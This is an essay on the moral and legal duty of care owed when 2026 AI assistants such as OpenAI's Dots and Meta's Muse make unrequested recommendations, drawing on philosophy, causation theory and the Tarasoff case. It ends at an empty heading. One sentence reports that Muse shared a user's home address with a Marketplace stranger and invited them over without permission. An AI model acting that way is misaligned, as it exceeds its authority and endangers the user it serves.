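# Duty of Care When an AI Assistant Recommends Actions Unasked

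## What is a proactive recommendation, and what is a duty of care?

A proactive recommendation is an AI assistant's unrequested suggestion that the user do something. Early chatbots made few of them. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that ChatGPT "began as a place you opened when you needed an answer". In the autumn of 2026, several companies released assistants for the general public that monitor a person's mail, calendar and other accounts and send suggestions without being asked. A user may now get a message saying that their internet bill has gone up, with a cheaper offer attached. The software raises the subject, following a design that a company chose.

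Human advisers have long faced a similar problem. An accountant can make a mistake when answering a client's question about a tax form, or can call the client unprompted and be just as mistaken in proposing a tax scheme. The unprompted mistake can easily seem worse. How much care the makers of AI assistants must take depends partly on whether that intuition is right and whether it applies to software. If unrequested suggestions require no more care than answers, the rules that companies and regulators already apply to chatbots will probably be enough. If they require more, those rules leave a gap that widens as assistants make them more often.

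### From answering to acting

In their workshop proposal, *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain that people apply the word "proactive" to simple reminders, to software that recommends content and to systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them, although these work in quite different ways. Organisational psychologists use the word more strictly, for self-initiated behaviour that aims to improve a situation or prevent a problem. For questions of responsibility, cases can be sorted mainly by who chose the subject and who took the final step. The rising internet bill can illustrate five cases.

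1. A direct answer: the user asks why the bill rose, and the assistant explains that an introductory discount has ended.
2. An answer with an unrequested addition: the user asks the same thing, and the assistant explains about the discount, then recommends switching to another provider that sells the same speed for less.
3. A suggestion during a task: the user has told the assistant to draw up a household budget, and partway through the assistant suggests changing provider.
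4. A message out of the blue: the user has requested nothing that day, and the assistant, which has standing access to the mail account, sends a notification recommending the switch.
5. An action first and a report afterwards: the assistant changes the provider and then informs the user.

An unrequested addition, a suggestion during a task and an unprompted message are all proactive recommendations, because the assistant raises the subject and the user still decides. A direct answer is not one, because the user chose the subject by asking. An action reported afterwards is not one either, because the user has nothing left to decide, and any dispute is then about whether the assistant had authority to act at all. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* opens with this distinction between recommending and acting, describing a "big difference" between letting an assistant find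 a better deal on an internet bill and letting it sign the user up.

The lower boundary is harder to draw. A user who asks why a bill went up most likely wants to pay less, so a remark about cheaper providers is close to what the user wanted. Standing instructions make the boundary even less clear. With the new assistants, a user can state a goal once, such as spending less, and the assistant then works on it for weeks. A person who did that in October has, in a weak sense, asked for the suggestion that arrives in December. But the person chose only the goal, and the assistant chose the subject, the remedy and the day. It therefore seems best to treat "unasked" as a matter of degree and to count such messages as proactive recommendations with some prior invitation.

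### The assistants of 2026

OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September 2026. Its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". An agent is a program that uses software tools to carry out tasks, rather than only writing replies as a plain chatbot does. Each dot runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own computer and browser in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user and can also draw on any apps the user connects. Keverenge puts the number of available apps at more than 4,000.

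The forerunner of Dots was Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepared daily updates and could connect to email and calendar. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote that Pulse would help people "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask". This is a good reason to want such a product, since the people who most need a piece of advice are often those who would never think to ask for it. The examples that OpenAI staff showed to Platformer, a technology newsletter, were mild: Halloween costumes, sights to see on a trip to Arizona, and pescatarian dishes at a restaurant where the user had dinner plans.

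Suggestions from Dots concern people's money more directly than earlier ones did. OpenAI opened the product to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, and promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". A dot may notice an unexpected increase in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It may find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. These messages reach ordinary users with very little prompting. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had been sceptical of agents, describes setting up a dot on a phone and, without entering anything else, beginning to receive notifications about things it had flagged.

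OpenAI's permission rules treat research and action differently. When a dot does background research that nobody requested, it has only read-only tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that these tools cannot send messages, alter connected apps or control a browser. Any follow-up action goes through a separate check. Purchases need the user's approval, and only the user can change passwords. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, which users can set to require approval for a given action or to block it.

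Meta had launched Muse three weeks earlier, on 8 September, for adults in the United States. The summary of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can connect to email, calendar and health information. The full text of *Introducing Muse* states that the agent remembers what matters to a person "so it can make suggestions unprompted", and can act on a detail that the person mentioned only once. In Meta's examples, Muse can turn a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or propose a dinner party menu that suits the guests' dietary restrictions.

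Users choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it has, such as whether it can only read email or also send it. Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does on the internet. Users can also inspect a record of what Muse has done and plans to do. Meta also says it does not share conversations with its advertising systems. Even with these controls, TechSpot reports, Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over.

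Instinct comes from a startup of the same name, which has no connection with Meta. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, credits it with more or less starting the wave of proactive assistants, because it messaged users from the beginning about what it could do for them. Siegler, an investor and blogger who likes these products, says they monitor a person's inbox, calendar and to-do list, work out what to nudge the person about, and sometimes suggest actions they could take. Siegler thinks permission is key, but many early adopters already let their agents complete certain tasks in the background. Competitors were arriving quickly by late October, including Anthropic's Duet.

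The permission rules of Dots and Muse both control what the software does to the outside world, such as sending an email or moving money. A suggestion reaches only the user, so a dot can research a subject with read-only tools, arrive at bad advice and deliver it without triggering any of the approvals that OpenAI describes. The user approves the purchase or refund later, partly because of what the assistant suggested. Asking permission before acting is therefore a good safeguard against unwanted actions, but it does much less to protect against a poor suggestion that the user accepts.

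### What a duty of care is

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone who may foreseeably be affected by what one does or says. An adviser who takes reasonable care has met the duty even if the advice turns out badly. A duty of care is different from a duty to volunteer, which is an obligation to speak up without being asked. A stranger on a train may have no duty to comment on a fellow passenger's investments, but a stranger who chooses to comment may still have to be careful about what they say.

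Ethics and law use the duty of care for different purposes. In ethics, carelessness can deserve blame even when luck prevents any harm. In the common law, the tradition of England, the United States and many other countries, the duty is one part of negligence, the wrong of causing harm through carelessness. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty, fell short of the standard it set, and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates. Without such a loss, they usually have no claim, however reckless the advice. Courts also sometimes refuse to recognise a duty for reasons that have little to do with blame, for instance because careless words can spread to an unlimited number of people. An unrequested suggestion might therefore be morally careless without creating legal liability. Some laws also make a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless.

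Any claim about a duty of care involves three separate questions: whether a duty exists, what standard it sets, and who bears it. Suppose a neighbour recommends an investment while chatting on the stairs, and a financial adviser recommends the same investment in a letter to a client. The adviser plainly owes a legal duty, but it is doubtful that the neighbour does. The adviser must meet the standard of a competent professional, which requires much more than honesty and good will. If the adviser works for a firm, the client will normally seek compensation from the firm.

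"More care" could therefore mean three things. It could mean that speaking first creates a duty where a reply would have created none. It could mean that the duty exists in both cases but speaking first raises the standard, so that the assistant must, for example, check more facts before it sends a message than before it answers a question. Or it could mean that some responsibility moves from the user to the company. A user who asks a question has decided that the subject deserves attention, and perhaps bears part of the responsibility for acting on the reply. More of the burden may fall on the company when it sends a notification to a user who has made no such decision. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a company might agree that its assistant should check more before speaking first but deny that it owes users compensation when the checks fail.

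The duty could fall on the model, its developer, a business that deploys it, or the user. Philosophers disagree over whether a language model could ever owe anyone anything, but under current law it is not a person, and it has no money to pay damages. Developers do write rules of behaviour for their models, and such a rule may well require extra caution in unrequested suggestions. The rule is a specification that the company trains the model to follow or enforces through software built around it. When the model breaks the rule and someone gets hurt, the legal question is what the company did or failed to do. In legal terms, saying that an assistant "ought" to check a user's circumstances before recommending something means that the people who build and run it ought to make it do so.

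The developer has the most control over unrequested suggestions, because it sets when the assistant speaks, which data it may use and what happens if the user changes no settings. A business that deploys the assistant can have the next most control. OpenAI offers dots in Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, where an administrator manages access for everyone else. During a preview period, the administrator had to switch them on. From 18 November 2026, they became available by default in eligible workspaces unless the administrator opted out. If an employer or clinic does nothing, its staff may therefore receive suggestions that no one there decided to allow, and it is fair to ask whether doing nothing was careful enough. Users connect the apps, set the rules and give the approvals, and much consumer advice about these products tells them to do this well. It is less clear how much of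 the burden users can fairly carry when they have to guard against suggestions they did not expect.

### Two matched pairs

To test whether asking makes a difference, we can use a matched pair of cases in which the advice, the stakes and the user are the same, but the user asked in only one. Using two pairs, one about money and one about health, makes the comparison stronger. Both are invented, but the kind of access they assume is plausible. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists budgeting among the tasks for Dots, and OpenAI announced a "personal finance experience" in ChatGPT in May 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that everyone's agent will work around the clock to improve their health and finances, among other things.

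In the savings pair, a user keeps $10,000 in an ordinary savings account as a reserve against losing a job or having to replace a boiler. The assistant can see the balance in both versions. In the unasked version, it sends a message saying that the money is earning very little and that the user should consider moving it into an investment fund that holds shares. In the asked version, the user types, "Should I do something better with my savings?" and the assistant replies with the same advice, word for word. The risk is also the same in both versions, because share prices may be down when the user needs the money, and the user would then have to sell at a loss. The company behind the assistant earns nothing from the fund in either version, so a conflict of interest does not affect the comparison.

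In the medicine pair, the assistant can read a user's health information and messages. The user takes a prescribed drug and has told a friend about feeling dizzy. Dizziness is a known side effect of the drug, and the assistant suggests, unasked, that the user stop taking it. In the asked version, the user writes, "Could my tablets be making me dizzy, and should I stop them?" and receives the same advice. Following it could harm the user, because the illness the drug controls can return and some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. Saying nothing is also risky, since dizziness can cause a fall or be a sign of a more serious problem.

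Real cases will rarely match this closely, because asking conveys information. Someone who asks about stopping a drug is already weighing the idea and may have a doctor's appointment booked, while someone who gets an unprompted notification may never have connected the drug with their dizziness. If the assistant should be more careful with the second person only because it knows less about their state of mind, then the reason for care is the missing information, and asking matters only as a clue. The pairs therefore assume that the assistant has the same information in both versions.

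They also differ from each other in how much the 2026 permission rules could help. Moving the $10,000 is a transaction, so an assistant that follows those rules would have to get the user's consent first. But a user can stop taking a tablet without the assistant doing anything beyond sending the message, so no approval screen would appear.

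## Does suggesting carry more moral responsibility than answering?

Suppose that in both savings cases the user moves the $10,000 reserve into the share fund, share prices fall by 30%, the boiler breaks, and the user has to sell at a $3,000 loss. The advice and the loss are the same whether or not the user asked. If the company bears more responsibility when the user didn't ask, there must be some other reason.

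Five features might plausibly make suggesting carry more moral responsibility than answering: the assistant chose the subject; the user might never have thought of buying shares without the suggestion; no request authorised the advice; the assistant may have used information that the user did not realise it had; and the company may profit from what the user does next. Each feature yields an argument with two premises. The moral premise is that the feature makes an adviser more responsible for what follows. The comparative premise is that proactive recommendations have the feature and direct answers lack it or have less of it.

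The moral premises are mostly sound. The premises that compare suggesting with answering are harder to defend, because some questions are very open. A user who types "What should I do with my money?" has mentioned neither shares nor the reserve, and leaves the assistant almost as free as if the user had typed nothing. If answering an open question shares the features of suggesting unasked, then taking the initiative may only indicate those features and have no moral weight of its own.

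Philosophers have used matched pairs of cases for decades, often to ask whether killing is worse than letting die. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) describe a classic pair that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought the two men equally bad, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

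Two objections to his reasoning also apply to the savings pair. Shelly Kagan argued that a factor can matter in some settings and not in others, so one pair in which it makes no difference proves little about the rest. Scott Hill pointed out that the two men had different options, since Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith could not merely let him die. Similarly, an assistant can keep quiet when nobody has asked it anything, but it has to reply somehow to a user's question, even if only to say that it does not know.

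### Choosing the subject

Whoever decides what a person thinks about has some power over what that person does. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) describe a cafeteria director who finds that the order of the dishes influences what customers eat. They also discuss American workplace retirement plans, where new staff traditionally had to fill in a form to join. In one study, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employers instead enrolled everyone who did not opt out. Employees received the same information under both systems and were equally free to refuse.

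In the savings pair, the assistant raised a share fund when it could have raised other subjects, such as a credit-card debt, an account that pays more interest, or the age of the boiler. The user therefore spends the evening reading about share funds. Thaler and Sunstein accept that automatic enrolment may make some people worse off, such as employees who are very short of cash, but they expect the gains to exceed the losses. A company that sends the same savings message to millions is making a similar bet, and a user whose only reserve is $10,000 is among the likely losers. It seems fair to hold the company responsible for that bet.

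But answers steer people too. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) report in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that patients are far more likely to accept a risky procedure when told that 90% of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead. A patient who asked about the procedure is just as exposed to this effect as one who did not.

Someone who answers an open question chooses which options to present as well as how to word them. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note by a research organisation, describes a product manager at the bank Monzo who feels "the itch" to do something else and asks what the options are. The note's model reply lists founding a company, joining a younger startup, consulting and moving into venture capital, then asks what is behind the itch. The user asked for these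 suggestions, but may never think of an option the AI left out, such as asking Monzo for a different job.

The answerer's power to select therefore depends mainly on how open the question is. "Should I put my $10,000 reserve into this fund?" leaves very little. "Should I do something better with my savings?", the question in the savings pair, leaves a good deal, and "What should I do with my money?" leaves nearly all of it. Still, someone who asks an open question knows that they have handed over the selection and can easily ask what else was on the list, while someone who receives a notification may not notice that anyone made a selection. This difference is a reason for the company to say what else it considered, but a fairly weak reason to think the suggestion itself much worse.

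### Putting the idea in someone's head

A related argument is that an assistant seems more responsible for a loss if the user would never have bought the shares without its message than if it was replying to someone already thinking of buying them. The usual legal test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act.

Advice fits this test badly. Tony Honoré, who wrote the standard work on the subject with H. L. A. Hart, notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* (2001) that people usually decide for several reasons at once. We can therefore often say that advice contributed to a decision without being able to show that the person would have decided differently without it. For this reason, Hart and Honoré preferred to ask whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions jointly sufficient for the outcome. Even then,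 they were reluctant to call mere encouragement straightforwardly causal. A later encyclopedia entry, *Causation in the Law*, gives the example of someone who reminds a would-be killer, already driven by hatred, how much he hates his victim. An answer that encourages a user who has half decided to invest looks rather similar, while an unprompted suggestion gives the user the idea.

Under another theory, which the physiologist von Kries put forward in 1886, an act is a cause only if it significantly raised the probability of the outcome. Honoré gives the example of someone who wrongly blocks a path, forcing a walker to take a more dangerous route along a canal, and the walker falls in. Under this theory, the person who blocked the path caused the injury. But someone who delays a passenger, who then takes a later plane that crashes, did not cause the death, because the delay did not make a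 crash more likely.

We can apply this idea to the savings pair using invented figures for how many of every 100 users move their reserve into shares.

| | Assistant gives no advice | Assistant recommends the fund | Assistant warns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who did not ask | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Users who asked | 40 | 58 | 10 |

In each row, the recommendation causes 18 more users to move their money than would have with no advice. Those 18 make up 90% of the 20 who moved their money without having asked, but only about 31% of the 58 who moved their money after asking. The argument is therefore right so far, because when a particular user has lost money, we can be much more confident that the assistant caused the loss if the user never asked.

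The comparison reverses once we consider what the assistant could have said instead. A warning would have been good advice for the people who asked, and would have left only 10 of them in shares. A bad answer therefore puts 48 more people at risk than a good one would, while a bad suggestion puts 18 more people at risk than silence or a warning would. People who ask are often about to decide and ready to listen, so an adviser can do them great harm or good. The exact numbers do not matter, but the pattern is plausible wherever askers are undecided. A loss is easier to trace to the assistant when it supplied the idea, but careless answers may do more damage.

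### Advice that nobody requested

Unrequested advice can be an intrusion even when it is right. Duncan (2025), in *I Thought We Were Friends!*, observes that we generally permit friends to offer advice when a mere acquaintance may not. A relationship can therefore authorise advice, as a request can. Users of proactive assistants have usually given some permission by connecting their accounts, but what it covers depends on what they were told the access was for. The message about the fund is within that permission if the user gave the assistant the goal of earning more on savings, but probably not if the user connected the mail account to get rid of newsletters.

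But being intrusive is a different fault from being careless. A stranger who correctly tells someone that their marriage is failing has intruded, but may have been careful about the facts. The argument can connect the missing request to the $3,000 loss only by assuming that a person who asks for advice accepts part of the risk that it is wrong, while a person who did not ask accepts none. This is partly right, since someone who asks has at least chosen to consult this assistant. But the user who did not ask also accepts a risk by following the advice after reading the same words. The request shifts some of the responsibility to the asker, though probably not much if the assistant gave no hint that the money might be needed soon.

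Hinchman's *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005) argues that to advise someone is to invite them to trust you about what is good for them. If their trust is reasonable, it can give them a new reason to act. It is reasonable for them to accept the invitation if they have some evidence that your motives are not purely selfish, and if there is no good evidence that you are untrustworthy. They need to watch for warning signs, but they don't have to investigate you first.

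On this account, both messages in the savings pair invite trust, though the user who asked was already offering it. People have to deserve trust whether they seek it or accept it, so seeking it does not seem to carry more responsibility. A doctor is not allowed to be less careful because the patient came to the surgery. The account does support caution about how often an assistant speaks. Hinchman mentions a local eccentric who used to sit on a park bench under a sign reading "Free Advice", and adds that too much eagerness to advise typically defeats reasonable trust. Frequent suggestions should make a user more doubtful about each one, but the user may take them as a sign of diligence instead.

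Software may not be able to give advice in Hinchman's full sense, which requires the adviser to speak from a perspective of care for the person. But the company can design messages to sound caring, and it can benefit when users trust them. That is enough to make the company answerable for inviting that trust, equally in suggestions and in replies.

### What the assistant knows and what its provider earns

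Suppose the assistant has access to an email in which the user's employer announces redundancies. Recommending a share fund is now much harder to defend, because the user may need the reserve within months. It is reasonable to expect more of advisers who know more, because they can foresee more. Information also gives an adviser influence. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report led by Google DeepMind researchers, that extensive personalisation could make assistants especially helpful but also leaves people vulnerable to inappropriate influence.

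Hinchman writes that if someone who hardly knows you gives advice that presumes an intimate knowledge of your daily life, you need look no further for evidence that they are untrustworthy. This warning sign works with human advisers because a near-stranger cannot really have that knowledge. An assistant with months of access to a person's mail may have it, so the user cannot tell whether the message about the fund was based on a careful reading of everything, including the redundancy notice, or on a single bank statement. The user may well assume that the assistant read everything carefully.

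But the assistant has the same information when the user asks. The comparative premise holds only to the extent that people who ask know better what the assistant will look at. They probably do in the savings pair, since anyone who asks about savings expects it to check the balance. The difference in what users know is larger in the medicine pair. A user who writes "Could my tablets be making me dizzy?" has told the assistant about the symptom, while a user who receives the unprompted message mentioned it only to a friend. The assistant has the same facts in both versions, but only the first user knows that it has them. That user can correct a mistake, for instance by adding that the dizziness began before the prescription, while the second can do so only if the assistant says where it got the information.

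Profit is the most convincing of the five moral premises. If the company earns $50 whenever a user opens an account with the fund, its advice deserves more suspicion. Hinchman allows that an adviser with some self-interested motives may still be worth trusting, so a commission does not by itself make the advice untrustworthy, but it does call for more care. Again, though, this does not show that suggesting carries more responsibility than answering, because the company earns the same $50 when the user asks for advice.

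Making suggestions unasked gives a company more opportunities to sell. Imagine a million users with idle savings, of whom 3% ask about them in a given year. A company that waits for questions has 30,000 chances to earn its commission. A company that sends notifications has a million, and can send each one on the day after the user's wages arrive. Competition might restrain the company, since users can leave an assistant that gives them bad tips, but Sunstein and Thaler think this pressure works only partly, because sellers still have a great deal of freedom when customers have no settled preferences. Users are likely to have no settled preferences on subjects they have never thought about.

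Kagan's warning about matched pairs applies here. Frances Kamm has defended what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a Principle of Contextual Interaction, that a property can have different effects in different contexts. Making a suggestion unasked might make no moral difference when the company earns nothing, but a large one when it earns a commission, just as feeds built to hold people's attention are more worrying than neutral lists. The original savings pair could not show this because it excludes a commission.

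A provider can have aims other than money. Forethought would like assistants to raise important considerations for society that a user has overlooked. In one of its examples, a legislative aide asks which health bills a senator should prioritise, wanting bills that can pass and will be popular in the senator's state. In the model reply, the assistant answers the question and then says it will "flag separately" a pandemic preparedness bill that meets neither aim very well. This unrequested suggestion serves the public. The assistant's openness is important because pretending that the bill met the aide's criteria would have steered the aide towards someone else's goal, however good that goal was.

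### Does the user's free decision clear the company?

The company can argue that the user is an adult who read the message, could have deleted it, and chose to buy the fund. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare summarise Hart and Honoré's general rule that when a voluntary act comes between an earlier act and a later event, we do not normally attribute the event to the earlier act, even if the event would not have happened without it. Ordinary people seem to reason this way too. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds good empirical support in recent experimental psychology for the two principles behind Hart and Honoré's theory, abnormality and choice.

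There is also a moral case for the rule. Honoré argues that if a student's success in an exam belonged equally to every parent, teacher, doctor and friend who made it possible, it would no longer be specially the student's. We keep a sense of who we are partly by treating some results, good and bad, as our own. If the company has to answer for every choice a user makes after reading its messages, those choices are no longer quite the user's own. Many people would find that insulting, with some justification.

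But the rule is narrower than the defence requires. In Honoré's account, a later deliberate act cuts off responsibility when the person acting meant to bring about the harm. The user who bought the fund wanted to earn more, not to sell at a loss. They also acted on a reason that the assistant had given them. According to *Causation in the Law*, people appear to bear more risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they give them an opportunity to do. A shop that sells someone a ladder gives them an opportunity to climb onto the roof, while a neighbour who says the roof is safe gives them a reason to. The entry adds that this is surely not a difference in causation, so it must be a judgement about who should carry the risk.

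Honoré places advising among the weaker kinds of influence. We say that someone who coerces or deceives another person caused them to act, but we don't usually say this of someone who advised them. The user's decision therefore reduces the company's share of responsibility without removing it. Some critics would set causation aside and ask who should bear the risk. For an assistant with millions of users, this approach suggests that the company should, because it can test its savings messages and observe the results across many accounts, while each user sees one message and could lose their only reserve.

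If the defence is right that a user's free decision breaks the connection between a suggestion and a loss, companies also can't advertise the gains that follow from suggestions as their assistants' achievements. In OpenAI's example of the television refund, the user approves the suggestion before getting the money, so by that reasoning the assistant can't be credited with the refund.

The defence that the user decided freely helps the company equally whether or not the user asked, unless the decision is less free in one case. It might be less free when the suggestion is unasked, because someone who asks may already have compared a few alternatives, while someone who gets a notification sees one option and a button. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly suggestions actually sway people.

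### Speaking and keeping silent

In the medicine pair, suppose the assistant has read the message about dizziness and does nothing, and the user falls down the stairs. The company built the software to read the user's messages and decide when to speak, so the company cannot plausibly say it had nothing to do with the fall. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that only confused thinking could make failing to prevent something seem much like having no part in it. If silence is also a choice, it is unclear why speaking should need a special defence.

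Thaler and Sunstein strengthen this objection. They argue that an employer cannot avoid influencing how much its staff save, because it has to choose a default contribution for those who do nothing, and "no law of nature" makes that default zero. They also report that one employer offered its staff, unasked, a plan that increased their retirement contributions with every pay rise. Those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 11.6% in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. Most of the staff would have been worse off if the employer had waited for them to ask.

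All this is good evidence against treating silence as innocent, but two choices can both have consequences and still need different amounts of justification. Philippa Foot, as the encyclopedia entry describes, distinguished four ways a person can be connected with a harmful sequence of events: starting it, keeping it going when it would have stopped, removing something that was blocking it, or failing to stop it. She counted the first two as doing harm and the other two as allowing it.

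Foot's distinction fits the savings pair only loosely, because she was thinking of cases such as runaway trolleys, and here the user's own decision comes between the advice and the loss. Even so, an unrequested recommendation to buy the fund starts the sequence that ends in the loss, and a bad reply to a user who is wondering about shares sustains a sequence that might otherwise have ended. Both count as doing harm. Telling a user who has already decided to invest how to open the account is closer to removing an obstacle, and saying nothing is failing to stop the sequence. The line between doing and allowing therefore separates advice from silence, but not suggestions from answers.

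Kamm offers a reason why the line between harming and failing to help might matter. A person we fail to help loses only what they would have had through our help, while a person we harm loses something they had independently of us. The $3,000 belonged to the user before the assistant said anything, but the higher return the user misses if the assistant keeps quiet would have come only with its help. The tablets, too, were controlling the illness without the assistant, while a warning about dizziness would have been a benefit from it. But many users pay for the help, which complicates the argument. Someone who subscribes to an assistant that promises to notice problems has a better claim to a warning than a stranger does, and in some relationships the adviser may have a duty to volunteer advice.

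Warren Quinn's account of doing and allowing harm helps explain what "more responsibility" could mean. Quinn thought that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but that an unjustified case of either can be equally bad. He compared this to privacy. The police can justify entering a home against the owner's wishes more easily than ordinary citizens can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, a request may make advice easier to justify, because someone wants it and is waiting for it. But a careless answer may be as serious a fault as an equally careless suggestion, or more serious, because the person was relying on the reply.

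The cafeteria also differs from the assistant because the director has to put the dishes in some order, while nobody has to send a message about savings today. The company does have to choose a threshold, since even "never mention money" is a setting that affects what users do. Thaler and Sunstein treat steps that go beyond the inevitable separately. Putting fruit before dessert is a mild intervention in an order that has to exist anyway. Moving the desserts to another part of the room is more intrusive, and it is optional. An unrequested recommendation is more like moving the desserts, so it needs a justification other than the fact that some influence is unavoidable.

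Kamm describes a trolley heading for five people, which a bystander can turn onto another track, where it will kill five others. If doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it, the bystander could do either, but Kamm thinks it is clear that the bystander must not turn the trolley. By the same reasoning, an assistant should not volunteer a recommendation that is as likely to hurt the user as to help, and by the same amount. If the user has asked, the assistant can't really stay silent, and it should say that the arguments are evenly balanced.

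### Three positions on initiative

Someone could still argue that only stakes and accuracy matter, not who takes the initiative. Who spoke first seems trivial compared with the difference in stakes between wrongly recommending that someone stop a heart drug, which can kill them, and suggesting the wrong Halloween costume. A higher standard for suggestions would also lead the assistant to withhold some good ones, which would hurt people who do not know what to ask. On this view, both versions of the savings pair need the same checks. Both versions of the medicine pair also need the same checks as each other, but more of them because the stakes are higher.

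This position is right that stakes matter, but the accuracy of advice depends partly on whether the person asked for it. People who ask about investing are probably more likely to have money to spare than people who don't. The same advice about share funds may suit most of those who ask and be wrong for most of the people who would receive it as a notification. To be equally accurate, the company would have to find out more before sending the notification. A company that cared only about stakes and accuracy would therefore often check more before making a suggestion than before answering a question.

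This is what we should expect if initiative matters as a sign of other features. Whether the user asked then makes no difference in the savings pair, where everything else is equal. It makes a difference in practice because an assistant that speaks unasked usually has more subjects to choose from, a less prepared user, a less visible source of information, and more opportunities to earn a commission. The assistant should then take nearly as much care in answering an open question as in making a suggestion. In the medicine pair, the user who asks has already named the act, so the answer may need slightly fewer checks, though it must still be right about the drug.

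The remaining position is that initiative matters in itself. Its defenders have to find a difference between suggesting and answering that remains when everything else is equal, including how open the question is. Most of the five features fail that test. The strongest candidate is that an assistant can stay silent if nobody has asked it anything, but not if it has received even a very open question. In the savings pair, the company should therefore send the message only if buying the fund is clearly better for the user than leaving the money alone, whereas a reply only has to be the best one available. Whether this difference is a moral one depends on whether doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. When the expected benefits and harms are equal, people who think it is harder to justify will prefer silence, and people who don't will be indifferent.

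The evidence favours treating initiative mainly as a sign and, for those who accept the distinction, giving this preference for silence a little extra weight. That weight would rarely decide a case by itself, since benefits and harms seldom balance exactly. In the medicine pair, the assistant does not have to choose between recommending that the user stop taking the medicine and saying nothing. It can say that dizziness is a known side effect and that the user should speak to a pharmacist or doctor before changing anything. That message is better than silence under all three positions, and also a better answer to the user who asked.

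## When is it wrong to stay silent?

In the medicine pair, once the assistant has read about the user's dizziness, a careful message is better than silence. But the company would be at fault for staying silent only if it had a duty to volunteer information. Courts have been reluctant to recognise such duties, and many of the exceptions involve professionals who already had facts that someone else needed.

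### What strangers owe each other

The common law generally does not require people to rescue or warn strangers. A strong swimmer may walk past a stranger who is drowning, and a passer-by who smells gas need not knock on the door. This rule roughly follows the moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and it keeps people from being held responsible for every misfortune they could have prevented.

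The general rule that people have no legal duty to help or warn others has three main exceptions. A special relationship can create a duty, as between a hospital and its patients. Someone who created a danger, for instance by spilling oil on a road, has to warn approaching drivers. And someone who takes on a task may have to complete it carefully, especially if other people have relied on them. A swimmer who shouts "I'll get him" and then changes his mind may leave the drowning man worse off, because the other rescuers have stayed on the beach.

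The exception for created dangers clearly applies to some assistants. Suppose an assistant recommends a herbal remedy and later reads that the user takes a drug that the remedy weakens. The assistant helped create the danger, so the company that provides it can't claim a stranger's freedom to say nothing. It is harder to decide what the company owes when the danger came from somewhere else, such as a doctor's prescription.

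### A threat made in therapy

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did, but let him go because they thought he was rational. The psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take further action. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

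In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, the California Supreme Court had to decide whether the account in the complaint by Tarasoff's parents could support a claim. Writing for the majority, Tobriner (1976) accepted that people generally have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers, but held that the therapists' relationship with their patient, Poddar, made them an exception. Once a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim or telling the police.

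The campus police had also heard about the threat. The court held that this knowledge did not by itself oblige them to warn Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

Psychiatric organisations told the court that predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. Tobriner replied that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. Another judge, Mosk, agreed that the parents could sue, because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing, but he objected to making therapists liable for failing to predict one. Most American states have since followed the decision in some form. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 more that permit it.

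### Questions a patient does not know to ask

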